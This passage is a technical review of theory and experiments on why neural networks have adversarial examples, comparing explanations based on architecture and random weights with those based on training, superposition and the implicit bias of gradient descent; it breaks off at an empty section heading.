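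Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, report more generally that for linear and quadratic classifiers, the distance to an error in a random direction exceeds the worst-case distance by a factor proportional to √n. A classifier can therefore pass many tests with random noise and still have an adversarial example close to nearly every input.

### From linear functions to random networks

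Some arguments from dimension apply to every classifier, however it is built. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, inputs are random points on a sphere of radius 1, and the correct class is the half, northern or southern, that contains the point. In high dimensions, nearly all of the sphere's surface is close to the equator, which is the true boundary between the classes. With 150,528 dimensions, at most 0.26% of the points are more than about 0.05 from it, so a small change to nearly any input can change even a perfect classifier's answer.

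Daniely and Schacham objected that such results depend on the distribution of the inputs. People recognise objects in photographs despite faint changes, so a robust classifier for photographs evidently exists, and the question is why networks are not robust too. Daniely and Schacham proved that a random ReLU network has adversarial examples whatever the inputs are, provided that each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed non-zero input and nearly every draw of the weights, some change of about 1/√d of the input's length, up to a logarithmic factor, flips the sign of the output. A random linear function needs a change of essentially the same size.

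The mechanism is easiest to see in the two-layer networks that Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Scale the input so that its length is √d, which makes its typical entry about 1. The network has one output, f(x), and its sign is the predicted class. With suitably scaled random weights and a smooth activation function, three things hold with high probability:

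- The output f(x) is at most a small constant in size, since it is a sum of many random terms that mostly cancel.
- The gradient of f has a length of about 1, or at least a length that does not shrink as d grows.
- Moving the input by a distance r changes the gradient by only about r/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

The output and its gradient both have size about 1, so an attacker has to move the input a distance of about 1 to flip the output's sign. The gradient barely changes over that distance, so the function is almost linear and one step along the gradient is enough. The input has length √d, so the step is about 1/√d of the input's length.

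The slope of a ReLU network jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, which breaks the third step. Bubeck and colleagues showed that these jumps largely cancel in a wide network, so the gradient still changes little over the distance the attacker moves the input. They also found that, for ReLU, the attacker can use the same direction for all inputs, namely the sum of the first-layer weight vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its output weight. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to a much wider range of activation functions. The size of the input change, relative to the input, still tends to zero as the input dimension and the width grow.

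*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proved the result for ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. The theorem does not depend on whether χ is above or below 1, because rescaling a ReLU network's weights changes no labels. A proof for convolutional networks took longer because these networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and so contain far fewer independent random numbers. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) used a Fourier decomposition to split a random convolution into small independent pieces and bound the singular values of each. It found that, for typical inputs, a single gradient step of about 1/√d times the input's length again suffices.

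All of these theorems assume independent random weights, a single output and Euclidean distance. Their other conditions differ.

| Theorem | Depth and activation function | Condition on width | Method that finds the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed depth, ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the one before | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues, smooth case | Two layers, smooth | Less than exponential in the input dimension | One gradient step |
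| Bubeck and colleagues, ReLU case | Two layers, ReLU | Somewhat larger than the input dimension, but far less than exponential in it | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed depth, ReLU | Narrowest layer larger than a power of the logarithm of the widest | One gradient step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Fixed depth, convolutional, smooth | Width may not increase too much from layer to layer | One gradient step |

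The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues assumes fixed depth. This matters because the guaranteed distance includes a constant that grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the guarantee weakens as the network gets deeper. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a random ReLU network is essentially constant if its depth grows fast enough with the input dimension. Such a network gives almost every input the same answer, so it has hardly any adversarial examples, even at the high input dimensions that make shallower random networks vulnerable.

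The random network in these theorems has modest local sensitivity, with a gradient of length about 1. The adversarial example is close because the output is small compared with the length of the input. In the certified-radius formula, this means that the margin is low and L is not high. Measuring only the Jacobian norm would therefore not reveal that the network has adversarial examples close to its inputs.

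### The objection that deployed networks are trained

Networks used in practice are trained. An untrained network's output for a photograph depends on the random draw of its weights, and nothing has made its margin large. Training raises the margins of the training images but also changes the gradients, so the distance to the boundary could grow or shrink. The theorems for random networks do not show which effect is larger, because training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another. Bartlett and colleagues list as an open question whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour of random ones.

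Some results suggest that part of the mechanism persists after training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, which is linear apart from a final conversion to a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% after the fast gradient sign method changed each pixel by up to 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits. The model was trained and had no hidden layers, so the failure did not depend on depth or on untrained weights.

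Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on ReLU networks with two to eight layers, trained to classify MNIST digits as odd or even. They scaled the images to a length of 28, the square root of the number of pixels, so that the theorem's predicted distance was about 1. For most of the 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units. This is roughly the predicted scale, though several times the predicted distance. Because the theorem does not specify its constants, it is hard to refute with one data set of a single input size.

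*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the linear explanation. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region it is exactly linear. In trained networks, an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more region boundaries than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation, but the result refutes only the version in which both images share one linear region. The proofs for random networks rely on a weaker version, which allows many neurons to switch on or off as long as the overall gradient changes little. Counting regions does not measure how much the gradient changes, so the weaker version could still hold for trained networks.

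There is also direct evidence that training changes sensitivity, and random initial weights cannot explain that change. Farid found that training makes each layer of Pythia, a family of open language models, stretch small differences more, although the directions that successive layers stretch become less aligned.

Goodfellow and colleagues themselves did not think that the architecture makes adversarial examples unavoidable. A linear classifier cannot be constant near each training image and still give different images different scores, but a network with a wide enough hidden layer can approximate a function that does both. They concluded that training has to target robustness explicitly, because ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training images without requiring the function to be flat around them.

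## The view that training makes networks sensitive

Any network that confidently separates two inputs must be sensitive to changes somewhere between them. Suppose a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog are a distance of 10 apart, and a trained network gives "dog" a probability of 0.01 for the first and 0.99 for the second. The probability rises by 0.98 along the straight line between them, so its slope must reach at least 0.098 somewhere along it.

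If the probability rises evenly between the two photographs, the slope is 0.098 throughout and small input changes have little effect. But if nearly all of the rise happens within 0.1 of the cat photograph, the slope there is about 10, and a change of length 0.1 is enough to change the answer to "dog". The task requires a boundary between the two photographs, but not one so close to either of them. Blaming training for the sensitivity therefore requires showing that it places boundaries closer to the data than the task does.

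### Where trained networks are most sensitive

Storm and colleagues mapped the sensitivity of trained networks across their input space. Their simplest task used 40,000 points in a plane, each labelled +1 or −1 depending on whether it lay inside or outside a circle. They trained fully connected tanh networks of several widths and depths on 90% of the points, using the squared difference between output and label as the loss. Every network was at least 98% accurate. They then computed the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which is the average logarithmic growth per layer of the small input change that grows most between the input and the last hidden layer.

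In narrow, deep networks, the exponent formed a ridge of large positive values along the circle, with much lower values on both sides. The direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to the ridge. Fluid dynamicists use ridges of this kind to divide a flow into regions, and here the ridge divided the plane into the two classes.

The height of the ridge depended more on the data than on the depth. Multiplying the exponent by the number of layers gives the logarithm of the total stretch, and on the ridge this product levelled off as Storm and colleagues added layers. Their explanation is that training pushes the output to change by about 1 between neighbouring points on opposite sides of the circle, and once a network can do that, more stretching brings no benefit. Their preprint also reports that packing the points more densely made the ridge higher, as this explanation predicts.

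The preprint also describes networks with eight hidden layers of 50 neurons that started from three weight variances, one below the edge of chaos, one on it and one above. After training, all three had exponents centred near zero. The published version adds the condition that the initial exponents must not be too large. Under that condition, training largely erased the differences that the theory of random networks predicts.

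The ridge faded as the layers became wider. The total stretch on the boundary stayed about the same, while the stretch at the centre of the plane grew roughly in proportion to the width, until the two were equal. The width at which this happened grew exponentially with depth. Very wide networks can classify the points even if only the last layer is trained and the hidden weights keep their random initial values, so a ridge is less necessary. Storm and colleagues suggest that this may explain why wider networks resist attacks better. Their measurements do not test the idea, because they record stretching in the last hidden layer, not the distance from the data to the boundary.

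They trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons each on the MNIST handwritten digits, and it classified 98.88% of the images correctly. To show its 784-dimensional input space in two dimensions, they added a layer of two neurons before the output and retrained only that layer and the output layer. The images formed ten clusters, one for each digit. Exponents were small or negative in the middle of a cluster and larger around its edges.

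Test images with larger exponents had higher error rates and higher predictive uncertainty. Storm and colleagues measured this uncertainty by training ten networks from different initial weights, averaging their probabilities and computing the entropy of the average. The entropy is zero if all the probability falls on one digit and largest if it is spread evenly over all ten. Results were similar for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

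These correlations are good evidence that the ridges follow the decision boundaries, but they would also appear in a classifier whose boundaries were as far from the data as possible. Ambiguous digits lie near a boundary in any reasonable classifier, and errors are common there. One adversarial attack in the same experiment is more informative because it shows that low sensitivity at an image does not rule out a steep region close by. The attack started inside the cluster of 9s, where the exponent was small, crossed a region of large exponents and ended among the 4s, where the exponent was lower again.

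In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) found ridges along the decision boundaries of neural ODEs, networks that replace separate layers with a continuous flow. The early part of the flow straightened the curved boundary, and the later part pushed the classes further apart.

### When sensitivity peaks on the boundary

In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki prove that a boundary need not have a ridge. Whether it has one depends on the loss function and on which of the network's outputs one examines. Their simplest case has two equally common classes. The inputs in each class follow a normal distribution with the same variance σ² in every direction, and the centres of the classes are a distance D apart. The best boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. Let r be an input's distance from this surface, positive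 on the side of class one and negative on the other.

The logarithm of the odds in favour of class one is α · r, where α = D/σ². The best possible estimate of the probability of class one is therefore

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αr)).

The slope of this curve is α · p · (1 − p), which equals

(α/4) · sech²(αr/2),

where sech is 1 divided by the hyperbolic cosine. The slope is greatest at r = 0, so the sensitivity of the probability has a ridge exactly on the boundary.

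With centres 2 apart and a variance of 1/2, α is 4 and each centre is one unit from the boundary. The sensitivity of the probability is then 1 on the boundary and 0.07 at the centre of either class. The sensitivity of the best score depends on the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The best score under this loss is the log odds, α · r, whose slope is 4 everywhere. Under squared error with labels of +1 and −1, the best score is 2p − 1, whose slope is again highest on the boundary.

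| Distance from the boundary | Probability of class one | Slope of the probability | Slope of the cross-entropy score | Slope of the squared-error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.001 | 4 | 0.003 |

All three outputs have the same decision boundary, so an attacker needs a change of the same length to cross it in each case. A ridge is therefore not a defect in itself. In this example the boundary is already halfway between the centres, and moving it further from one class would bring it closer to the other.

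With three or more classes, sensitivity can even have a local minimum at the boundary. Panahi and colleagues prove this for three equally common classes whose centres form an equilateral triangle. Along each boundary, two classes are equally probable. Near the middle of the triangle, where the third class has a probability above about 24%, the class probabilities are less sensitive on the boundary than just beside it, while farther out they are more sensitive on the boundary. In both cases, they are most sensitive to movement straight across the boundary. A small trained network reproduced the minimum and the maximum at the predicted places.

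Storm and colleagues measured sensitivity in hidden layers, where the theory guarantees even less. *Dynamics to decision* gives an example with two hidden neurons, one of which has no effect on the output. The hidden sensitivity is 1.01 on the boundary and 2.04 one unit away, because that neuron is steepest there. In a network trained to separate two interleaved crescents of points, 19% of the test points had a higher hidden sensitivity than the nearest point on the boundary.

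The exact formulas assume normal distributions and a network that has reached the lowest possible loss, and neither assumption holds for networks trained on photographs. The formulas still show that a map of sensitivity is not enough to determine whether a boundary is too close to the data. Determining this requires an explanation of why training would produce a closer boundary rather than a more distant one.

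### Patterns that predict well but break easily

One possible reason training makes networks sensitive is that fragile patterns help them classify the training data. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe an experiment that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. They altered images so that a network misclassified them, labelled each image with the wrong class the network had assigned, and trained a new network on the result. The new network learned to recognise unaltered images correctly.

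To a person, the new training set would look entirely mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat". Only the faint alterations connected the images to their labels. If the alterations had been meaningless, the network could not have learned anything about ordinary cats from them. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that images contain patterns that predict the class but can be reversed by a small change. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that lowers the loss, however fragile.

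This explanation attributes the sensitivity partly to the data, since the patterns exist whichever network learns from them. Another interpretation of the experiment is that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each network represents it, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

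### Features that share neurons

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in the space of its neurons' values. A layer with 20 neurons can have only 20 mutually perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can represent many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it.

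On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 shifts the reading of the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, although each feature contributes only 0.005. The sum grows as it does in the linear argument from dimension, but here the learned overlaps determine which changes add up.

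Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstructed them. Making the features rarer increased the superposition and made the networks more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features settled into opposite pairs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that when inputs are changed by a tenth of their average length, vulnerability more than triples as superposition forms. Making the networks more robust through adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to raise the loss, also reduced the superposition.

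Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they used indirect measures. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's values as a sum of a few learned features, and found that these reconstructed the layer values of adversarially trained networks more accurately. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both results fit the hypothesis, but a layer whose values vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis could not measure how much of ResNet18's vulnerability superposition causes.

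Stevinson and colleagues controlled the overlap by inserting a narrow layer before the final scores. In an artificial task where the correct answer was known for any changed input, a layer with one dimension per class learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attacks failed. With three times as many classes as dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. Attacks also transferred more often between networks with similar overlaps. They transferred in 98% of cases when the data led every network to learn the same arrangement, and in 5% when the data allowed the arrangements to differ.

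They then trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. When the network had only two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would change the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. The two-dimensional network was also less accurate, at 59% against 89%. Without any narrow layer, stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 because it made the network use fewer dimensions.

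Superposition is therefore enough to make a network fragile, but Stevinson and colleagues do not consider it necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that their evidence from deep networks consists of correlations with the final layer's weights and does not cover features inside the network. Superposition also depends on both the architecture, which fixes the number of neurons, and training, which determines how the features share them.

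### How gradient descent can choose a fragile solution

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that for some two-layer ReLU networks, gradient descent finds a fragile network even though a robust one exists for the same task. This is the most direct kind of evidence that training makes networks sensitive.

Their simplest example works for any even number of inputs. Take 10,000 inputs and 10,000 training examples, where each example has the value 100 in its own input and 0 in all the others. Half of the examples have the label +1 and half have −1. Two networks classify them all correctly, each with one hidden neuron per example and output weights of +1 or −1:

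- In the robust network, each neuron multiplies its input by 0.02 and subtracts 1. It produces 1 for its own example and is firmly off for every other.
- In the fragile network, each neuron multiplies its input by 0.01 and subtracts nothing. It produces 1 for its own example and sits exactly at the point of switching on for every other.

In the fragile network, an attacker can add 0.02 to each of the 5,000 inputs that belong to the opposite class. Each of their neurons then produces only 0.0002, but together they contribute 1, which cancels the correct neuron's output. This change has length 1.41, and anything slightly longer flips the answer. In the robust network, the same 5,000 neurons stay off, and flipping the answer takes a change of length 50.

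Gradient descent favours small weights, and the squares of all the weights and constants add up to 10,001 in the fragile network, compared with 20,004 in the robust one. Earlier theorems describe gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the proportions between its weights approach a stationary point of an optimisation problem. The problem is to minimise the sum of squares while keeping every training score on the correct side of zero and at least 1 in size. Solving it also puts a linear classifier's boundary as far from the data as possible, but in a two-layer network, minimising the sum of squares can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the data.

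The weights keep growing as the loss approaches zero, so the raw sensitivity of the scores to input changes grows without limit. Eventually, this growth mostly rescales the scores and leaves the decision boundary in place, so the network's fragility comes from the relative sizes of the weights rather than their overall size.

Vardi and colleagues proved that every stationary point is fragile if the training examples are nearly perpendicular and not too numerous. For m examples of length √d, with a fixed share in each class, a change of size about √(d/m), up to a constant factor, flips the network's answer, while a robust network withstands changes of about √d. The same direction, up to sign, changes the answer for every example and every network that gradient flow can reach. The result holds for any width and any starting weights, provided that training succeeds.

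The theorem covers only training examples, and random data satisfy its conditions only if there are far fewer examples than input dimensions. In experiments with up to 1,000 input dimensions, Vardi and colleagues found the same fragility with many more examples than dimensions. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the proof to new inputs. Their data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. Gradient flow reaches a network that classifies new inputs almost perfectly, yet a change of about √(d/k) flips its classifications, so high test accuracy does not show that a network is robust. A robust network could use one neuron per cluster, so that only one direction would affect the output near any input. The trained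 network is instead sensitive to all k cluster directions, much as a linear classifier would be.

The conditions are restrictive at realistic sizes. With 10,000 inputs and perpendicular centres of length 100, they allow at most 26 clusters if the standard deviation within a cluster is 0.01 per input. The two distances are then about 20 and 100, ignoring unknown constants. Because these are sufficient conditions, networks may also be fragile when the conditions don't hold. The proof does not cover networks with more than two layers.

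*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that after a finite number of steps of ordinary gradient descent, each hidden neuron represents an average of all the cluster centres in its class. An attacker can then affect every cluster's contribution at once by moving an input against one average and towards the other. The proof requires small initial weights and a number of inputs that grows at least as the tenth power of the number of clusters, but the averaging also appeared in a synthetic test with ten clusters and only 3,072 inputs.

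Li and colleagues found an exception when the labels identify each example's cluster instead of just its class. Gradient descent then learns one cluster per neuron, and the resulting two-class classifier is as robust as possible up to a constant factor. A fragile network could also fit these finer labels, but gradient descent does not find it. Whether gradient descent leads to a fragile solution therefore depends on how finely the labels divide the data.

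They tested this with ResNet18 by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, and the MNIST digits into odd and even. Networks trained on all ten classes withstood attacks on the two-group task better than networks trained only on the two groups. But finer labels cannot fully solve the problem, since Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every image they tried in networks trained on all ten digits.

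## Evidence on whether architecture or training is the cause

The two explanations predict different measurements. If the architecture causes the sensitivity, a network should be sensitive before training, its sensitivity should grow by a roughly constant factor with each added layer, and training should change it little. If training causes the sensitivity, an untrained network should have little of it, and it should rise as the network fits its data, by an amount that depends on the labels and the number of examples. The explanations also differ on width. In mean-field theory, the growth factor per layer is the same at every large width, whereas under the training explanation, width matters because it affects how easily a network can fit the data.

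### Kent's experiments

Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, measured the susceptibility ratio of untrained and trained networks at many depths. This ratio is the size of the change in a network's output divided by the size of the change in its input. To find a harmful input change of a given length, Kent took five gradient steps that increased the distance between the original and altered outputs, resetting the change to that length after each step. Kent then took the geometric mean of the ratios over many inputs and several lengths to get one value for each network. The ratio stayed fairly stable when the length varied a thousandfold.

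Kent measured lengths as the root mean square of the entries, which makes the ratio larger than the Euclidean one when the output has fewer entries than the input. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and 101 classes, it is larger by a factor of √(150,528/101), or about 39, so a ratio of 781 corresponds to a Euclidean sensitivity of about 20.

Kent trained ResNets, which have residual connections, and plain convolutional networks on Food-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of dish. The plain networks had 2 to 64 layers, each consisting of a convolution, batch normalisation and ReLU. They had 32, 64, 128 or 256 channels, the convolutional equivalent of width. Kent attacked the trained networks on test photographs that all of them classified correctly. For the untrained comparison, Kent gave the plain networks random weights and attacked them on random noise.

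| Layers | Untrained, on noise | Trained, on photographs | Trained ratio divided by untrained ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52–0.75 | 577–610 | 770–1,170 |
| 4 | 0.61–1.02 | 1,470–1,696 | 1,440–2,780 |
| 8 | 1.3–2.8 | 2,144–2,537 | 770–1,860 |
| 16 | 7.1–15.5 | 2,361–2,846 | 150–400 |
| 32 | 92–135 | 2,988–3,257 | 22–35 |
| 64 | 49–96 | 2,046–3,103 | 21–51 |

Each range covers the four widths. Before training, depth has about the effect that mean-field theory predicts. The ratio grew by an average of 18% to 20% per layer from 2 layers to 32, close to the 21% that the theory gives for networks with batch normalisation. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because the calculation is for random directions in fully connected networks, while Kent attacked convolutional ones. Wider untrained networks were, if anything, slightly less sensitive. Kent did not explain the dip at 64 layers.

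After training, the ratio for the 32-layer networks was only about five times that for the 2-layer networks. The ResNets varied even less, with ratios of 781, 791, 854, 893 and 847 for 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers. The 152-layer ResNet had more than eight times as many layers as the 18-layer one, but its ratio was only 8% higher. Depth alone can therefore make an untrained network sensitive, but it explains little of the difference between Kent's trained networks and almost none of the high ratio of a trained two-layer network.

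### What Kent's comparison leaves open

Training may not be the only cause of the thousandfold increase at two layers, because Kent changed the inputs from noise to photographs at the same time as the weights. The inputs alone can make a large difference. When batch normalisation uses the statistics of the current batch, it cancels the overall contrast of the inputs, so halving the contrast doubles the sensitivity. If the photographs varied a quarter as much as the noise, an untrained network would be four times as sensitive to changes in the photographs as to changes in the noise.

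The structure of the inputs also matters. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that batch normalisation can make the Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth, even when no weight matrix stretches its input and there is no activation function. Their proof compares two nearly identical batches, one with no variation in some direction and the other with very slight variation there. Layer after layer, normalisation enlarges that slight variation until the outputs are clearly different.

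Soleymani and colleagues chose the weights to produce this effect, so typical networks may behave differently. But they found a related pattern on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where noise that added new directions of variation to an image reduced accuracy and margins much more than equally strong noise within the image's existing directions. Photographs vary little in many directions, while random noise varies in all of them, so a batch-normalised network could be more sensitive to changes in photographs than in random noise, whatever its weights.

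The scale of the scores is another confound. Kent trained with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the scores grow, even after the network classifies an example correctly. At 32 layers, a 30-fold increase in the scores would account for the whole difference between Kent's untrained and trained networks, even if the decision boundary did not move. At two layers, the scores would have to grow about a thousandfold, which is harder to believe, but Kent's measurements do not rule it out.

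Kent checked the ratio against a measure that does not depend on scale, the share of its accuracy that a network keeps under attack. Among the trained networks, those with higher ratios tended to keep less, with a correlation of −0.911 at an attack size of 0.01. The deeper plain networks therefore probably had boundaries closer to the photographs. The same check cannot compare trained networks with untrained ones, because an untrained network has almost no accuracy to lose.

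The ratio is also an average over attacks of only five steps each, so it is not an upper bound on sensitivity, and stronger attacks could change the comparison between depths. Kent proposed estimating a certified radius by dividing the output's distance from the decision boundary by the ratio, but acknowledged that this would substantially overestimate the radius.

### Following sensitivity through training

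In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) computed the Jacobian at every training example at intervals during training. Each time, they recorded the largest norm, which is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. On MNIST1D, their smallest data set, with 4,000 training examples of 40 numbers each, the largest norm grew 63-fold in a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons and 40-fold in one with 65,536. Each network's architecture and inputs stayed the same, so the increase came from training.

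A lower bound computed at the training examples could miss steep regions between them. Khromov and Singh tested this on a problem with two inputs. The largest norm at the training points was 136, and a search over a million points found 144. For the 256-neuron network, adding about a million mixtures of examples also changed the bound little. These checks support using the lower bound to measure sensitivity near the data, but not over the whole input space.

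The lower bound (the largest Jacobian norm) also rose in ResNet50 and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. ResNet50's upper bound (the product of layer norms) was already about 10²⁷ before training, and the gap between the two bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude. The fitted trends imply that between epochs 60 and 90 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the product grew about 19-fold while the largest Jacobian norm grew by 22%. Tracking only the product would have greatly exaggerated how much the network was changing.

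*Optimization-Induced Dynamics of Lipschitz Continuity in Neural Networks* (Luo, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed theory of how the Lipschitz constant changes during training. It describes how the gradients and their random variation between batches change the layers' spectral norms. Luo's thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), includes this work and shows mathematically that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant grows without limit near convergence. This does not establish that sensitivity near the data also grows without limit. In one of Khromov and Singh's runs, the largest Jacobian norm rose from 0.37 to 9.9 in 10,000 epochs, then to 19.4 over the next 40,000.

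Their experiments on depth are the most direct test of Kent's inference. They trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 neurons on MNIST1D and measured sensitivity on the same examples before and after training. Before training, sensitivity fell steeply with depth from two hidden layers on, following a fitted power law in which doubling the depth cut the largest norm to about a sixth. After training, doubling the depth quadrupled the largest norm.

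Khromov and Singh's untrained fully connected networks became less sensitive with depth, while Kent's untrained networks became more sensitive, probably because of different starting conditions. Khromov and Singh's networks had no batch normalisation, and mean-field theory predicts this decline for initial weights with χ below 1. Batch normalisation gave Kent's networks a growth factor above 1 regardless of the size of their weights. Training therefore produced the increase with depth in Khromov and Singh's networks, whereas much of the increase in Kent's plain networks was present before training.

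Khromov and Singh also changed the training data while keeping the architecture fixed. Training the 256-neuron network on 4,000 examples instead of 100 raised its sensitivity about fourfold, according to the fitted trend. With convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, they replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones. Sensitivity rose as long as the network could fit the wrong labels and fell once there were too many to fit. The architecture explanation does not predict either change.

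Score scale still complicates these comparisons. Applying softmax, which converts scores to probabilities, greatly reduced the measured sensitivity of a network trained with cross-entropy. But the growth may not be only a matter of scale, because probabilities near 0 or 1 barely change with the input, even close to a boundary. Networks trained with squared error provide better evidence because their targets of 0 and 1 limit the scores at the training examples. Their sensitivity also grew substantially. Some of that growth may still reflect scale, since the scores had to grow from their small initial values to the targets, and Khromov and Singh did not divide the sensitivity by the margin.

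### Where studies of width and initial weights disagree

In Khromov and Singh's convolutional networks, sensitivity first rose with width and then fell. In one set of networks on CIFAR-10, the largest Jacobian norm was 148 with 5 channels in the first layer, 634 with 7, 756 with 10, 172 with 20, 124 with 30 and 106 with 40. The peak was close to the width at which a network has as many weights as there are training examples. A network of that size can barely fit all the examples, and its output has to change sharply to do so, while a larger network can fit them smoothly.

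Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found the opposite trend for wide networks. They trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and measured the share of images whose predicted class did not change under attack. With the same penalty for unstable predictions, this share fell steadily as they widened a 34-layer network up to tenfold, even though accuracy on unaltered images rose. Kent found no clear effect of width in trained networks.

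These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things in networks trained in different ways. Khromov and Singh measured the maximum of a quantity that depends on the scale of the scores, in networks trained without any robustness penalty. Wu and colleagues counted labels, which don't change when the scores are rescaled, in networks trained to resist attack. Neither study shows that wider networks are more robust, or less robust, in general.

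Differences in accuracy, as well as scale, make networks hard to compare. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, the share of stable predictions fell as training proceeded, which seems to favour the training explanation. But they point out that an untrained network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable. A network must lose some stability to distinguish the classes at all, so a fair comparison needs networks that are about equally accurate.

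In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied average sensitivity to random input changes. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST, with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384, and again found that sensitivity rose and then fell as width increased. Deeper networks were more sensitive when the initial weights had a variance of 2/N, but less sensitive when the variance was 1/N. In mean-field terms, χ is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, where each layer multiplies a typical difference by about 0.71.

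The initial weights could still have such a clear effect after training because training barely changed them. Theorists call this lazy training, and it is common in very wide networks with standard initial weights. Storm and colleagues had found that training largely erased the effect of the initial weights' variance, but their networks were only 50 neurons wide, so the weights probably had to change more. Zhu and colleagues also trained two-layer networks from much smaller initial weights, which changed a great deal. These networks were less sensitive than the lazily trained ones, so larger weight changes during training do not always mean greater sensitivity.

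Lazy training also provides the strongest support for the architecture explanation. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) proves that two-layer networks whose weights end up close to their starting values remain vulnerable to a single gradient step of about 1/√d of the input's length, where d is the input dimension. The theorems for random networks give the same distance. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports that vulnerability grows as √d before training. In practice, the dependence on dimension persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but weakened with stronger regularisation. Continuing to train after the loss had reached its minimum sometimes improved test accuracy while severely damaging robustness.

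Published theoretical results disagree about the effects of width and depth partly because they are upper bounds. Zhu and colleagues compared their bound on average sensitivity with two earlier ones for the same kind of initial weights. Their bound levels off as width grows, while the earlier two grow at least as fast as the square root of the width. One of the earlier bounds grows exponentially with depth, while theirs grows only polynomially. Growth in such bounds, like growth in the product of layer norms, is weak evidence about the cause of sensitivity.

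### Measurements on transformers

Evidence from transformers is less direct. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) tracked a GPT-2 language model through training and found no systematic drift in two measures of how well its last layer separates different prompts. The normalised margin between prompts stayed at about 0.2 and the other measure at about 0.002. However, a model can keep its least separated inputs the same distance apart as before while stretching other differences much more.

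Upper bounds are too loose to show whether architecture or training is the cause. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), for example, gives a bound of 10²⁶⁴ for a 145-million-parameter transformer that matches the accuracy of an ordinary one. Farid's results for Pythia are more relevant. Stretching within each layer increased, which favours training as a cause, but the layers also became less aligned, so the increase overstates any growth in the whole model.

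### An experiment that would separate the causes

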